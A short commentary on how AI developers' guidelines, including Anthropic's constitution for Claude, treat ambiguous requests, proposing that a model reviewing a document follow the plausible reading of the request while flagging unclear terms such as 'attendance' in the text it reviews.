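Developers' guidelines for their models mostly concern unclear requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude favours the most plausible reading of a request, and the company says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. These aims are reasonably compatible when the user can reply, but the model must still judge how much doubt justifies a question.

In a review, however, the request may be clear while the document is not. "Check the reasoning in this paragraph" has an obvious meaning, but that doesn't settle whether the model should read an unclear term in the paragraph, such as "attendance", charitably. A guideline for reviewers could be to follow the most plausible reading of the request but report any term in the document whose meaning could change the conclusion. Users can already put this in a prompt, though no one appears to have measured how many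 real problems it would find or how many false alarms it would raise.
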